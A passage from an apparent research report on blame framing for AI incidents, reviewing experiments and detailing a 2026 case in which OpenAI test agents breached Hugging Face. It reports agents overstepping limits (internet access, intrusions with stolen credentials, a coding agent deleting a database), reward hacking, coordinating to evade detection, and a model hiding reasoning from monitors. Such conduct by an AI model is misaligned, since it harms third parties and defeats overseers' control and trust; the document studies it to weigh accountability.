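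On a scale from 1 to 100, students rated the company's responsibility at an average of 72 when the AI was described as the agent and 69 when it was described as the instrument. In a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI, however, the agent wording lowered the ratings, especially among more experienced students. Because the averages were so close, any reduction for some students must have come with an increase for others. In both versions, families were also preparing to sue the company, which may have made its role hard for any wording to hide.

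There is stronger evidence that such wording affects how people view the machine itself. In a doctoral dissertation, Petersen (2025) found that such wording can make AI seem more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an older experiment in which people gave more credit or blame to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

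Other researchers have found that developers get little protection from blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people, who assigned a lot of blame to both the developers and the users of harmful AI systems. Their last study could not test the effect of autonomy as intended, because the descriptions did not change how autonomous participants thought the AI was. Joo also cites research on self-driving cars, including studies in which, contrary to the critics' fear, people who saw a car as more autonomous blamed its manufacturer more, perhaps because a driver could do less wrong.

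### Blame when the developer has been careless

Most of these experiments contain little about what the developer did wrong. Carro and Lagnado tested this more directly with a story about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions and rated how much they blamed the AI and its user, from 0 to 100 for each.

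| What happened in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI sought power and chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

When the AI rather than the user chose the criminal method, people blamed the AI more and the user less. This supports critics who say an autonomous machine can draw blame away from a human. But making the AI seek power, as in many warnings of catastrophe, had almost no further effect on blame.

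In another experiment, also with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the scenario. When the AI chose to hack the banks and the developer had skipped security tests that might have caught the problem, participants gave the developer about 82 points of blame and the AI about 68. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had discovered the danger during testing but released the system anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave that developer about 78 points.

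Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. People treated the machine as a major cause and still held its careless developer responsible. This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that blaming a machine necessarily excuses a company.

However, participants read a story that stated exactly what the developer had done wrong. The critics fear that investigators and readers who hear about a rogue agent will never learn about the skipped test. This experiment can show that people still blame the developer when they know about a lapse, but not that they will learn about it.

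Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found a similar pattern in three studies with 628 people, which used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a rule or norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming one party more did lower blame for the other. This effect could help a company if reporters dwell on its agents' misconduct, but would hurt it if they dwell on an ignored alert.

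The size of the harm seems to affect blame less than who caused it, although no experiment has varied extinction framing and rogue-agent framing independently in the same study. The doomsday articles Hou and colleagues tested did not seem to shift blame away from companies, but the questions covered everyday incidents and misuse, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The answers might have differed for a serious break-in.

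### The person nearest the machine

Blaming a human instead of a machine can still misplace responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

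*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, that found something close to this effect. Participants were told that a two-member bank lending team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. They gave a human who had worked with an AI between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, than one who had worked with another human. They did so even when they imagined being that human themselves.

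Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a person, and this perception explained the effect better than their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind. The seriousness of the mistake made little difference. In the second study, participants gave the human working with the AI 66 points for irresponsible lending and 65 for a filing error. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

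These results weaken the claim that people will blame the machine whenever they can. But they are not encouraging for accountability, because the extra responsibility fell on a colleague who was not known to have done anything wrong. After a break-in, an inquiry might reject the explanation that an AI agent went rogue and instead blame the engineer on duty for misreading an alert. That could be just as convenient for executives who had set the deadline, loosened the rules or left too few people to watch the test.

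People can trace responsibility upwards if they know about pressure from above. Nyilasy and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which mechanics who had acted under pressure received less blame than executives. An inquiry therefore needs to find out who read the alert, what the engineer was told to do, and who gave that instruction.

### When a model's behaviour is evidence against its maker

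People who favour studying the machine first can reply that its behaviour is a cause of the harm. A manager's approval of a test doesn't by itself explain why hundreds of agents would break into a company's network. Investigators need to know what the agents did and why before they can tell whether a stricter limit or an earlier shutdown would have prevented the break-in.

The law often requires this kind of knowledge. Carro and Lagnado explain that someone seeking compensation generally has to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a developer skipped a test, the claimant's lawyer would want to show that the test would have revealed the dangerous behaviour. The lawyer would need to have the model studied, perhaps by running the test now. If the model fails immediately, the company will find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

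Blaming a machine also doesn't prevent people from suing its maker. The families of the two teenagers blamed the chatbots for the deaths and sued the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. These plaintiffs treat the machine's behaviour as part of their case against the company.

Investigators should also be able to describe that behaviour without treating the machine as morally responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some independence but whose goals and limits depend on human design and use. With this term, an investigator could report that an agent chose its own route into a network while making clear that people set its goal.

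Too much technical detail could still draw blame away from people. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the bank-hacking AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the human user fell from 50 points to 28, although participants could blame the user, the model and the tool as much as they liked. The user had only asked for money, and there was no developer in the story, so this does not show that a careless company would benefit in the same way. But a long report on how 1,200 agents divided up their work could give readers many agents to blame before it mentions a manager.

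The order of the questions therefore matters less than whether investigators connect the machine's behaviour to what people knew about it. If they find that an agent hid its activity from a monitor, for example, they can ask whether it had done so in earlier tests and, if so, who saw the results.

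## The 2026 agent incidents: what happened, how it was described and who investigated

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The fullest account of how the staff responded is the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, which describes the agents' actions in far more detail than the staff's decisions.

### Sixty-four days

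| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No shutdown |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a hacking test and the agents' message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Responders found an intruder with administrator rights on an internal tool | Took the tool offline, then brought back a rebuilt version with some weaknesses fixed |
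| July 7 | Leaders did not yet understand the importance of the message board | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 10–13 | Staff did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Let the tests run |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
| July 19–21 | A new alert, and then credentials that both companies recognised, pointed to OpenAI's agents | Stopped the hacking test on July 20 and told the public on July 21 |
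| July 23–29 | Staff found one more copy of the model still running | Reported the model family shut down by July 23, ended the main model's training and use on July 25, and switched off the last copy on July 29 |

The first date is the least certain. OpenAI places the team's observation "around the same time" as May 26 and does not explain what the team did next. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that nobody shut anything down. They count 64 days from that first date until OpenAI switched off the last copy.

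Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intruder who moved through the company's systems over a weekend and whom it detected early that week. This supports the dates of the break-in, since July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and Sunday. OpenAI also dates the first leak from Hugging Face's production systems to July 11. OpenAI's agents had found working Hugging Face credentials a day earlier, so the break-in can reasonably be dated from either day.

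OpenAI was slow to confirm these dates. Reuters reported in July that the break-in lasted from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI took several more days to connect it with its own agents, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, a blog post by the security company Gridinsoft. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. In its own report in August, OpenAI confirmed both points.

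A smaller disagreement is about when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI gives July 17, while Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16. On either date, OpenAI was asking as a worried customer and did not know that its own agents were responsible.

Responders knew on June 27 that the agents were using an internal tool as a message board, and an investigator would probably want to know what happened to that information. OpenAI reports that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the board or see why the agents' messages mattered. If so, nobody had told them what the responders had discovered more than a week earlier, and OpenAI chose its fixes without that information. Whoever restarted the tests may not have known either, in which case some responsibility would shift to the people who set the rules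 for reporting alerts.

OpenAI does not name the person who restarted the tests. It describes the decision in one sentence: "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." The chronology at the end of its report lists the agents' actions to the minute but omits the June 27 advice and the restart.

The fixes worked for just under two days. Shortly after midnight Universal Time on July 8, agents reached the public internet again, and later that day they created a new message board.

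OpenAI needed nine days to shut everything down after it knew that its agents were responsible. Staff apparently had trouble finding every copy of the model, and nothing in OpenAI's account of those days suggests that the agents resisted. OpenAI says it is now developing a tool that can find and stop tests across the company.

### Other incidents

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that OpenAI admitted the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services, though it considered none of these intrusions as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further security incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the companies themselves have since disclosed.

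Some of the activity happened earlier than the public first understood. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) describes evidence from outside investigators that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts before July. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but said it had no evidence linking this to the later break-in.

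Anthropic had incidents too. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, covers both companies under a heading about models that escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that other technology companies also disclosed that their agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites.

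*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier accident, outside any hacking test, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In late April, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had trouble with a login credential. It used another credential, which it found in an unrelated file, to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. An investigator would want to know why the agent had access to a credential that could delete the database, even though people might call this agent "rogue" as well.

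### What OpenAI disclosed and when

OpenAI publicly admitted its role only one day after making the connection, but it was slower to give details. On July 29, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's thorough account with OpenAI's short one.

Hugging Face's early account also needed correcting. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, lists later changes to the length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. These corrections partly justify OpenAI's caution, but OpenAI did not need to reconstruct thousands of agents' actions to disclose that staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

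OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, but that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the first observation in May, the advice of June 27 and the alert of July 5. According to Nguyen and colleagues, METR acknowledged that the review also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes worked.

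The most detailed outside review therefore covered the agents and almost none of the staff's decisions. Critics of rogue-agent framing fear this outcome. But OpenAI set the review's dates, so its narrow scope may have had more to do with who commissioned it than with anyone's interest in catastrophic risk.

In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed out in a letter that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and cut off access to it. If they are right, OpenAI had another warning before the break-in and did not disclose it publicly at the time.

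### Escaped machines or failed safeguards

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to emphasise the agents' independence. When it announced on July 16 that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the attack from start to finish, it did not know whose system it was. It had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so the language is unlikely to have begun as a corporate defence, although OpenAI could still benefit from it later. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) also quotes him as finding it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

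In its August report, OpenAI called the agents' behaviour "misaligned" and attributed it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents had tried to steal the answers to their test. The same report describes this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, as a long-standing problem that affects every leading language model. The exact combination of events may have been rare, but OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would look for a way to cheat.

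OpenAI also reports that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. OpenAI presents these results as reassurance for its customers, but they are also good evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' view that the company's choices mattered more than anything uncontrollable in the models. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove safeguards that would have distorted the test, but removing them made it more important to isolate the agents and respond to alerts.

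Press coverage changed as OpenAI released more information. On July 22, the technology site Engadget published *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026). Five weeks later, on the day of the technical report, it published *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), from the same day, opens with the alerts that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. These articles suggest that reporters shifted their focus from the models to the company once they had its staff's decisions to report.

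Other reporters kept using the word "rogue". In September, the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described an attack by "hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents". But the word did not always displace criticism of the company. Fortune called the event a "rogue AI incident" in an article that promised to explain what OpenAI had left out of its report. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) also reported experts' criticism of gaps in security and monitoring. These articles show that reporters could combine talk of rogue AI or lost control with criticism of the company, but they are too few to show which was more common.

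Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to treat the incident as a set of "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. They deny that liability is an especially new or difficult question. The lessons OpenAI drew partly support their view. OpenAI writes that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that old principles such as giving each user no more access than necessary are as important as ever. Three of the four areas where it plans changes (containment, monitoring and incident response) concern how it protects and supervises its systems. Under incident response, it promises to make clear who has the authority to stop a test.

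### The agents' conduct as a warning

Many researchers consider the agents' conduct the more important part of the story. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world and the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

Blumenthal's letter, citing METR, summarises the conduct that alarmed people most. The agents' messages showed concern about getting caught, and agents coordinated to avoid detection. Some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys so that others could continue. OpenAI had not intended any of this. Even if staff had stopped the test on June 27, a researcher would want to know why a model trained to solve problems had produced such plans, and whether a more capable model would be better at carrying them out.

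That concern grew with OpenAI's next model. According to the letter, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when aware of being monitored. Safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on to investigate the break-in, warned that technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder. They see this as a problem for accountability too, because a company cannot fully explain an incident if nobody can reconstruct what its agents did.

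Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the agents were uncontrollable. They are right if control means being able to switch the agents off, which OpenAI did when it finally tried. Their case is weaker if control means keeping running agents within set limits, because OpenAI's attempt to do that on July 5 and 6 failed within days. That failure was partly operational, since staff could have kept the tests closed until they understood the problem. But it also shows that a repair that might have fixed an ordinary software fault was not enough for agents that kept looking for other routes.

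The staff's decision to let the test continue may also have affected how later agents behaved. OpenAI reports that the agents that created the new message board on July 8 came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board was running. The model may therefore have learned to use a message board because staff let the earlier one operate, though OpenAI does not establish this.

Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI had seen such conduct before. Blumenthal cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that the break-in looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". If this is right, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that July's events were unforeseeable.

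### State attorneys general and Congress

Attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3. They blamed the company from the first paragraph of their letter, saying it "unleashed" a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They did not call the agents rogue. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaints or recommendations about human monitoring and all materials about the employees involved. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely.

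The attorneys general were already asking about staff when they wrote, three weeks before OpenAI published its account of the June 27 alert. They relied on press reports that earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected and that employees sometimes could not keep up with the data. They named consumer-protection and data-privacy laws as possible legal grounds.

Some observers think consumer law is a poor fit for an internal test of a product that nobody was selling, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Alabama and Montana nevertheless announced investigations of the incident as a data breach, according to Nguyen and colleagues' list of inquiries. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction.

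The Republican chairman and the leading Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee also requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). They asked how the models had got round the company's safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner.

Some of the politicians most worried about catastrophe also demanded details. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, asked OpenAI for its logs. In a follow-up letter, he called OpenAI's August 31 reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs, and criticised the company's "flawed cybersecurity practices".

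Blumenthal's letter of September 9 is a useful test of Nguyen and colleagues' fear that rogue-agent framing will lead investigators away from the company. He used the word "rogue" eight times, but this did not stop him from scrutinising OpenAI. In all seven of his numbered questions, he asked the company to account for something it did, knew or failed to notice. He asked how it had missed thousands of messages, whether it had restricted the outside reviewers, why it had released Astra, and when the board's safety committee had learned of the break-ins. None of the questions was specifically about the two decisions that matter most to Nguyen and colleagues, the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart, although OpenAI had published both dates two weeks earlier.

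Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation the same week. He promised to examine the incident "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop, and the title of his office's announcement mentioned both hacking and existential risk. His letter to Altman cited three Anthropic researchers who had just estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

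He also called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* adds that the criticism covered OpenAI's decision to continue testing. Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions and documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies and procedures by October 1.

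Extinction framing did not prevent this inquiry and may have helped start it. But Hawley gave the new evidence in OpenAI's report as his reason, so he might have opened it without the warnings. The subcommittee cannot fine OpenAI, and it is unclear how Hawley will divide its time between extinction and the restart.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can take companies to court. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency planned to demand information and testimony from executives at AI developers and at METR. An FTC official said that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had been concerned about the companies before the break-in, and that the break-in made the matter more urgent.

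Reuters described the investigation as the first by an American regulator into rogue AI agents, but Ferguson rejects the idea that an agent's independence excuses its maker. In an interview the week before, paraphrased by Reuters, he suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that result in hacks. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarises his position as refusing to hold software responsible just because a company has given it the power to act.

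Ferguson also shares some of the critics' suspicion of the companies' warnings. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned whether the companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development.

The FTC is acting under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* notes that the agency has used this authority against companies that did not take reasonable care of consumers' data. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that consumer-protection liability covers what a company's agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

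The FTC may still have trouble proving its case. Two years earlier, Ferguson objected to the agency's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people cannot avoid. His two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have been the ones misusing its tool, whereas OpenAI ran its agents itself. But under his injury standard, the FTC would have to show that the break-in seriously injured consumers, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

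Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, points out that the investigation became public a day after AI executives agreed to voluntary standards at the White House. President Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. Officials evidently don't have to believe in a coming catastrophe to investigate a company's lapses. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News, which reported that the agency was seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

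The European Commission has moved more slowly. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On December 4, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. It would investigate under the AI Act, but some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption protects the companies.

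### Remedies so far

None of these inquiries appears to have led to a fine, a court order or a settlement over the break-in by early December 2026. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI in July to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences and to release the details so that others could study them.

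OpenAI made its announced changes voluntarily and published them before the Senate and FTC investigations became public. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might well have stopped the test on June 27. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, but it has not publicly held anyone responsible for that day's advice or for the restart. It has dismissed three researchers who, according to Nguyen and colleagues, had raised alarms about its internal processes. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling" but do not establish that the alarms were the reason.

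## What the evidence predicts for discussion of AI incidents

By early December 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face had led to several investigations and no known penalty. The lack of a known penalty is weak evidence that rogue-agent framing protects companies, because investigations can take years. The investigations are also weak evidence against that view, since nobody knows how many would have opened if everyone had described the event as a security failure from the start. It is more useful to check each of the research's predictions about concern, coverage and official action separately.

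### Concern about present harms

Studies of worry predict that people's concern about fraud, bias and security failures will not fall when stories about extinction spread. This prediction deserves fairly high confidence because it agrees with most of the pandemic research, and because Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern when they tested headlines about AI. A similar prediction about people's priorities deserves less confidence, because there is stronger evidence that issues compete for priority.

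The 2026 record barely tests whether talk of catastrophic risk crowds out concern about AI incidents. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed with that statement. They could have agreed because they feared extinction, losing a job or AI agents breaking into networks. A useful poll would have asked about particular harms before and after the summer. Even if concern about those harms had stayed steady, that would not show whether crowding out had occurred, because the lawsuits over ChatGPT might have raised concern while talk of extinction lowered it.

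### Stories about the machine and stories about the company

In coverage of a single incident, stories about the machine should displace some stories about the company. The main reason to expect this is the Sewol study, in which the Korean government got less coverage when the ferry's owner got more. Because this is only an association from one study of one disaster, the prediction is only slightly more likely than not to be right.

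Nobody appears to have published a count of how the press covered the 2026 incidents, and critics have instead offered impressions and examples. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, from the week of OpenAI's announcement, concludes that national media mostly adopted the company's framing, but supports this with two headlines. The blogger ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* lists four more, including one from Deutsche Welle that said a model "went rogue". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), from October, says its writer had "lost count" of such stories. These critics may be right, but anyone could also compile a list of headlines that pointed the other way.

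Some early coverage did focus on human decisions rather than a rogue AI. Scientific American quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated on a task people gave it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, found three competing accounts eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Some people admired the models, others saw a warning of catastrophe, and a third group blamed the company. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, for example, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Readers could therefore find criticism of OpenAI within eight days, though Klonick did not measure how many of them saw it.

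The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that has at least two records of the same break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) describes an "autonomous AI agent", while OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) calls the agent "rogue". AI software wrote both summaries, so a tally of the words in them would partly measure how a language model paraphrases the news.

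An earlier study is a better model for a proper count. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Some articles described AI as having a mind, but such descriptions were not dominant, and they varied more by outlet than by region. Some writers used them to criticise the technology. The results of a count of the 2026 coverage could therefore depend heavily on which outlets a researcher chose, and the researcher would have to separate flattering descriptions of a company's AI from critical ones.

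An article that covers both catastrophic risk and operational accountability, as Booth's did in TIME, is consistent with crowding out and with its absence. The passages on loss of control might have taken space from those on OpenAI's monitoring.

### The first days

Displacement should be strongest early, when reporters depend on the company for facts. But in most incidents the company has less control over the first account. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders had detected 95 per cent of them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the break-in, but only OpenAI could explain what its agents had been doing and what its staff had known. Nguyen and colleagues note that almost everything known about the incident still comes from a handful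 of documents, mostly by the companies involved.

Coverage seems to have roughly followed the predicted sequence. On July 22, the day after OpenAI came forward, The Philadelphia Inquirer ran an Associated Press story under the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Three months later, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argued that commentators had first accepted the industry's story of powerful agents and that later reporting had revealed poor restrictions. Higgins goes too far in suggesting that the agents were not really hacking, since they used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. But the shift Higgins describes matches the change in Engadget's headlines between July and August.

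The same sequence would have occurred without any displacement, because reporters could hardly write about the advice of June 27 until OpenAI disclosed it on August 26. A fair test of displacement would look only at lapses that were already public. OpenAI admitted in its first announcement that it had loosened the models' safeguards for the test, so a researcher could check whether July stories that called the agents rogue mentioned this less often than other July stories did.

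Stories about lapses are therefore quite likely to be scarcest in the first days after an incident. It is much less certain that rogue-agent language makes them scarcer.

### What leads officials to act

Official action on an AI incident is likely to depend on legal powers and on who was harmed, as well as on media coverage. The prediction about legal powers deserves high confidence, because a regulator without authority over an incident cannot impose a fine, however much coverage the incident gets. The prediction about victims is more tentative.

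Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. The database's editors had tagged responses to 48 of them. Richards and colleagues did not find that responses were more likely when it was clear who was responsible. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. With so few responses, chance could produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

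Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with responses. Most involved deepfakes. But these "responses" were largely the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators. Across the whole database, only five of the 163 tagged reports were voluntary official statements from a developer or deployer. The result therefore shows that people demand action even without a known culprit, but it provides little evidence about whether they get it.

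Comparisons between individual cases are more relevant. Large technology companies responded seriously when a regulator had jurisdiction, but often superficially when none did. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when a later incident harmed another organisation, it began an official inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to obtain a substantial response, though only a few cases support this.

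The Hugging Face investigations fit that pattern. The victim was a well-known company that had reported the attack to the police, and state officials could use data-breach and consumer-protection laws. But the break-in also received heavy coverage, so this case cannot show which of these factors mattered. Isolating the effect of publicity would require an equally serious incident with a similar victim and similar laws but little coverage.

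Two studies give a rough idea of how often remedies follow AI incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 per cent of the incidents they studied, usually after outside pressure. Their keyword search of reports did not distinguish shutdowns ordered by regulators from those chosen by companies. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. About 37 per cent led to sanctions or corrections and 55 per cent to criticism, while officials announced investigations in three incidents. The 37 per cent includes voluntary repairs by developers and help for victims from third parties. The sample covered only incidents that were already under investigation or had caused significant public concern, so the figure for all incidents is probably lower.

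Neither study compares incidents that the press blamed on a machine with incidents that it blamed on a company. The databases are also poorly suited to studying the effect of having no coverage at all. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages before an incident reaches a public database: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. If half the incidents that reached each stage passed it, one in 16 would reach the database. Dramatic incidents are more likely to pass all four stages than slow or systemic ones, and an ignored alert that led to no break-in would almost never do so.

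The investigations that did open have the same limitation as evidence. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, but that count doesn't show whether the word "rogue" raised or lowered the number. If nobody had used it, 25 might have written because the company's fault was plainer, or five because the event seemed like an ordinary breach.

Framing might also affect which remedy officials choose, even if it doesn't change how many officials act. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick, a law professor, argues that fear of an overpowering machine leads legislators to favor such measures when they should require independent audits, secure testing and compensation for victims.

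The bill is a weaker example than Klonick suggests. It would also require companies to report safety incidents, which Klonick lists among the better remedies. Requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would address an operational problem too, since OpenAI needed nine days to find and switch off every copy of its model. But the ability to stop a test would not have helped on June 27, when staff advised that stopping was unnecessary.

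### A test using daily coverage

A researcher could test for displacement by collecting every story about the break-in from a fixed list of outlets. The period might run from July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack, to November 30. Two people working separately would record whether each story described the agents as having escaped control, mentioned human extinction, or named an operational lapse. A story could do any combination of these, or none.

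People would have to read the stories to sort them, because a search for "rogue" would put Scientific American's article, which disputes the word, in the wrong group. The Inquirer's headline needs its own category because it attributes the "rogue" description to OpenAI. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count a widely carried Associated Press story once, which measures editorial decisions, or once for every outlet that carries it, which comes closer to measuring what readers saw.

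The researcher would then estimate this equation from the daily counts:

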